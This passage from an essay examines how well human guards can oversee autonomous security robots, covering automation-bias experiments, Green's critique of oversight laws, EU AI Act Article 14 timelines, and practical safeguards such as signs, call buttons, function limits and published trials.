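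Some research is more optimistic. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and that a good rule for choosing which robot to help next worked better than helping them in order of arrival. But its simulated robots were surveying an area, where waiting mostly wastes time. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes letting robots decide whether to join the queue or try to solve the problem alone. That is sensible when a robot's path is blocked, but when a robot has stopped a person, it would remove the human decision just when the guard is busiest.

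### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Even a guard with only one robot may approve its mistakes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot that had said it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

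When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). Across all the cases where the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Random disagreement is worse than no advice, because a robot that contradicts people who are right 72 per cent of the time is wrong 72 per cent of the time. Random agreement also did some harm, because it raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100.

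The participants weren't professional guards. Nobody told them which answers had been right, so they couldn't learn that the robot was useless. Many real guards also lack this kind of feedback. If a guard dismisses an alert and the person walks away, the guard may never find out whether dismissing it was right.

People deferred less in Lin and colleagues' simulated city, where average trust dropped from about 4 out of 5 to about 2.5 when the robot's verdict didn't match the visible signs of danger. Participants had 20 seconds to look at each scene and could view it again, whereas Holbrook and colleagues showed each image for less than a second. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people who stuck to their answer had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who gave in (49). A guard can probably check a robot better when he has good evidence of his own, such as a fixed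 camera or a colleague at the scene, than when he has only the robot's video and label.

Rare events are a separate difficulty. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people sorting images missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one version where 10 per cent of images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's answers usually helped, but not in that version. If each of three reviewers independently misses 55 per cent of targets, a majority vote misses 57 per cent.

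In the earlier patrol example, about one alert in 23 was genuine, but the proportion can be much lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey about computer security, cites one large centre where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), overloaded operators tend either to ignore the display or to approve whatever it recommends. Ignoring it is a reasonable response to a long run of false alarms, but the operator may then miss a real incident.

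Supervisors may not know how much they are missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them. A guard makes the same mistake if he confirms that a robot is online and charged but never tests whether it would detect an intruder.

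### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen relied on human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot. A token click can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. People with discretion often follow bad advice and override good advice, and explaining an algorithm's output can make them trust the output more even when it is wrong.

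Green's police examples are close to security work. Officers in London who were checking live facial recognition judged three times as many matches correct as really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

This leads to Green's second objection, that oversight rules make faulty systems look safe enough to buy. A vendor can advertise software as better than human judgement and then, when critics complain, point to the human who checks it. That person also tends to get the blame for a mistake, as the remote guard might in Ruth's case.

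The critique is strongest where a guard has to judge a prediction, such as whether a face matches or a man intends to steal. It is weaker for a robot rolling towards a wheelchair, because the guard can see the danger without understanding the software. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So oversight can work for judgements about people, but a buyer needs evidence that it works at their site.

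### Can better oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An employer can change all three.

According to the research Green reviews, training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even with explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Training would probably help most if it covered the robot's past mistakes, so that the guard learns which alerts to doubt.

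Making the guard decide before he sees the robot's verdict is promising, and Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring a period of deliberation first. But their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still deferred to the robot. Besides deciding first, a guard may need enough time and evidence to form a view worth defending.

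Staged incidents could help guards notice rare events. People missed fewer targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. A manager might therefore mix recorded break-ins into the feed, and should track both misses and false alarms. Staged incidents can also test guards. A guard who catches 18 of 20 could have a true success rate of about 68 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that guards miss fewer than one in 20, a firm would need about 60 staged incidents without a miss.

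The 70 per cent finding and the queueing figures give clearer support for limiting the workload. Buyers should also ask how much human checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For a security firm, a similar difference could mean that one robot needs about a third more guard hours for checking than another with almost the same advertised accuracy.

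The guard also needs real power to stop the robot. If he must ask a supervisor first, or his bonus depends on keeping the robots moving, he may hesitate too long. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have overlooked how employers design the overseer's job.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to override the system's output and stop it in a safe state, according to activeMind.legal. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit is not in a safe state.

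According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. For remote facial recognition, at least two such people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm 9 per cent. If they look at the same blurred picture, however, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be nearer 30 per cent.

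These rules do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October.

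Many patrol robots may never fall under Article 14. For example, using a private robot to report someone lying on the ground, without identifying them, probably isn't a listed use. The requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias is also weak, since people who know about the bias still show it. A regulator would learn more from the results of staged incidents than from a training certificate.

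Another duty, in force since 2 August 2026, is that people must generally be told when they are interacting with an AI system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A talking robot may therefore have to identify itself as a machine, unless this is obvious. But the duty doesn't cover telling passers-by whether a person is listening or who can overrule the robot, which they also need to know.

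### Signs, call buttons, limits and trials

| Measure | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign saying what the robot decides and who controls it | Wrong guesses about its powers | Many people won't read it |
| Working call button | Getting help, or challenging the robot | Somebody has to answer |
| Separate limits for each function | Mistakes the guard doesn't catch | The robot does less |
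| Trial with published results | Claims that nobody has tested | Takes time, and owners may object |

The cheapest measure is a sign, which could read, "This robot drives itself. A guard at Northgate Security can see and hear you. Only the guard can ask you to leave." A phone number and a short code for the robot would let people complain about the right machine. The company would have to change the sign whenever a software update changed what the robot decides.

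Expectations of security robots do need correcting. William Plante, who works for a security company, writes in ASIS International's *Revolutionizing Security* that many customers expect much more independent decision-making than current robots offer. He describes a Californian aerospace company that introduced its robots at staff meetings and let staff name them, after which staff quickly accepted them. Such meetings are a good opportunity to explain what a robot can't do, which staff won't learn from choosing its name.

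A call button helps more than a sign when something has gone wrong, as long as the call goes to someone other than the guard supervising the robots. A guard who is already supervising six robots could take nearly three minutes to answer. The person who answers should also have the authority to move the robot away.

Limits on each function protect people even when every human is distracted. A mall can let its robot steer by itself but disable blocking, or require a guard's approval each time. The limit should be in the software or hardware, since a busy guard can forget a written policy. These limits are the best starting point for a landlord who can't afford constant supervision, though they make the robot less useful against a determined thief.

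Only a trial can show whether the other measures work. Green proposes that before government agencies use an algorithm, they justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight of it works, and get public approval. For a police robot, the evidence could include the share of staged incidents that guards caught, how long callers waited and how often the robot stopped somebody by mistake. The police should publish those figures even if the trial goes badly.

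Green's proposal doesn't cover private owners. A city could allow robots on the pavement only if their owners publish the results, and an insurer could ask for the same figures before covering a mall. Owners may object that the results would show thieves where the gaps in security are, but they could publish totals without revealing routes or camera positions.
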